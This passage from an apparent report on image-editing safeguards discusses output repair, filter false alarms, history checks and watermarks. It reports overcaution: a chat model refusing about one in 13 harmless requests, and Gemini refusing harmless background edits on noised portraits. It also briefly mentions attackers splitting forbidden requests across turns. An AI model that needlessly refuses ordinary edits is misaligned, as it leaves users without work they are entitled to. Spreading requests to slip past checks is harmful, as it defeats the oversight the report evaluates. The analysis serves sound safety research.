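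Google DeepMind says it filters and labels the training data for its image generator, tests for unsafe content and adds a watermark to every output. Experiments show that Google's service also reacts to what users upload. In the *MIRAGE* protection tests, Gemini refused to edit most portraits whose added noise resembled forbidden material, although the instruction asked only for an office background. This suggests that the service checks the photograph, but it doesn't show whether the service considers the person and the new setting together.

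### Repairing the finished picture

An output filter normally blocks a picture or lets it through. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, try to repair it instead. SafeEditor is a unified multimodal model that works in rounds:

1. It receives the user's prompt and the finished picture.
2. It describes the picture, compares it with a written policy and decides whether to accept it.
3. If it doesn't accept the picture, it proposes a change, draws a new version and returns to the second step.

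The team trained it on 27,253 examples. GPT-4o judged each training picture and suggested changes, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the new versions.

On unsafe prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from 85.26% to 94.35%, cutting the unsafe share by about 60%. PromptGuard, which changes the prompt instead of the picture, reached 96.92%, but its pictures matched the request much less well. A CLIP score for the match between prompt and picture fell from 33.57 to 25.06 with PromptGuard, but only to 32.55 with SafeEditor.

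SafeEditor also seems to cause very few false alarms:

| Method | Where it acts | False alarms on three sets of prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LatentGuard | Prompt | 17–29% |
| GuardT2I | Prompt | About 1% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 10–17% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 31–38% |
| SafeEditor | Picture | 0–0.35% |

However, the comparison is biased towards SafeEditor. The test counts a false alarm whenever another method flags a harmless picture, but counts one for SafeEditor only if it still hasn't accepted the picture after three rounds of editing. It therefore counts no error when SafeEditor needlessly changes a harmless picture and then accepts the result. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for this test, and SafeEditor, which learned from GPT-4o's judgements, should agree with them more often than the other methods do.

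An unnecessary change matters in a background edit because the background is what the user asked for. An actor who requests a courtroom and gets an office wasn't refused, but still doesn't have the picture they requested.

SafeEditor receives the subject and setting together, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on images generated from text, not on edited photographs. They also excluded political content and other context-dependent categories, so SafeEditor hasn't learned a policy that would classify the mayor's picture as unsafe.

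With such a policy, a repair could replace the courtroom, which would undo the edit, or replace the mayor with a stranger, which would keep the scene and remove the false claim about a real person. The second repair would be useful to someone who only wanted a picture of a trial, and it would defeat an attacker, who needs the likeness. But a model trained to make the smallest possible change might alter the face only slightly, and viewers might still recognise the mayor.

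### Using the conversation history

A check with access to the whole conversation can compare the latest picture with the first upload. This would reveal the fake courtroom behind the mayor, no matter how many steps the user took to add it.

It is uncertain how much a history check would help. For the commercial systems in UniSAFE, four turns produced only slightly more harm than a single edit, so the check could remove only a small part of the harm there. It could help more against people who deliberately spread a forbidden request over several turns.

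OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes a review in which automated systems and human reviewers check conversations for patterns that suggest biological misuse, and the company suspends some accounts. This kind of review happens after the service has returned the picture. It can stop someone who keeps making false pictures, but it may come too late if the mayor's opponent needs only one.

The history also ends when the user opens a new conversation or switches services. A watermark could preserve a little of it. OpenAI now adds SynthID, the watermark Google DeepMind uses, to its pictures. If both companies checked uploads for it, each could tell when a picture had already been through the other's generator. But many innocent users also edit a picture more than once, so the mark would only be a reason to look more closely. OpenAI presents the watermark as a way to show where a picture came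 from, not as a check on uploads.

### The cost of refusing harmless edits

Replacing a background is an ordinary request, so each additional check will mostly act on people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI measured this cost for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, using thousands of synthetic conversations, some of them with uploaded images:

| Safeguards | Unsafe output avoided | Needless refusal avoided |
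| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking of prompts and outputs | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 97.5% | 83.0% |

The chat model's refusals reduced the unsafe rate by about a fifth, from 3.1% to 2.5%. They also raised the rate of needless refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%, because the chat model refused about one in 13 of the harmless requests that had passed the other checks.

Suppose these rates applied to a service with 10,000 edits, of which 100 are harmful. The chat model's refusals would prevent 100 × 0.006 = 0.6 unsafe pictures and block 9,900 × 0.069 ≈ 683 harmless requests. A real service should block fewer harmless requests, because the synthetic conversations were meant to test the policies and everyday requests are probably easier to classify. But when nearly all users are harmless, a small improvement in safety may not justify blocking so many of their requests.

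Published false-alarm rates for the same filter can also differ widely. GuardT2I wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless cases in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it blocked 73% of the captions in one ordinary collection and 48% in another. The teams used different prompts and may have used different cut-offs. A provider therefore can't rely on a published rate and has to measure its own on the requests its users make.

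Neither OpenAI's figures nor the filter comparisons measure background edits separately. The matched test could do this. Three of its four cases are harmless, and the share of these that a service refuses is its over-refusal rate for background edits. The actor in the defendant's seat is the hardest of the three, because it has the same setting as the forbidden picture and only the person's identity makes the edit acceptable.
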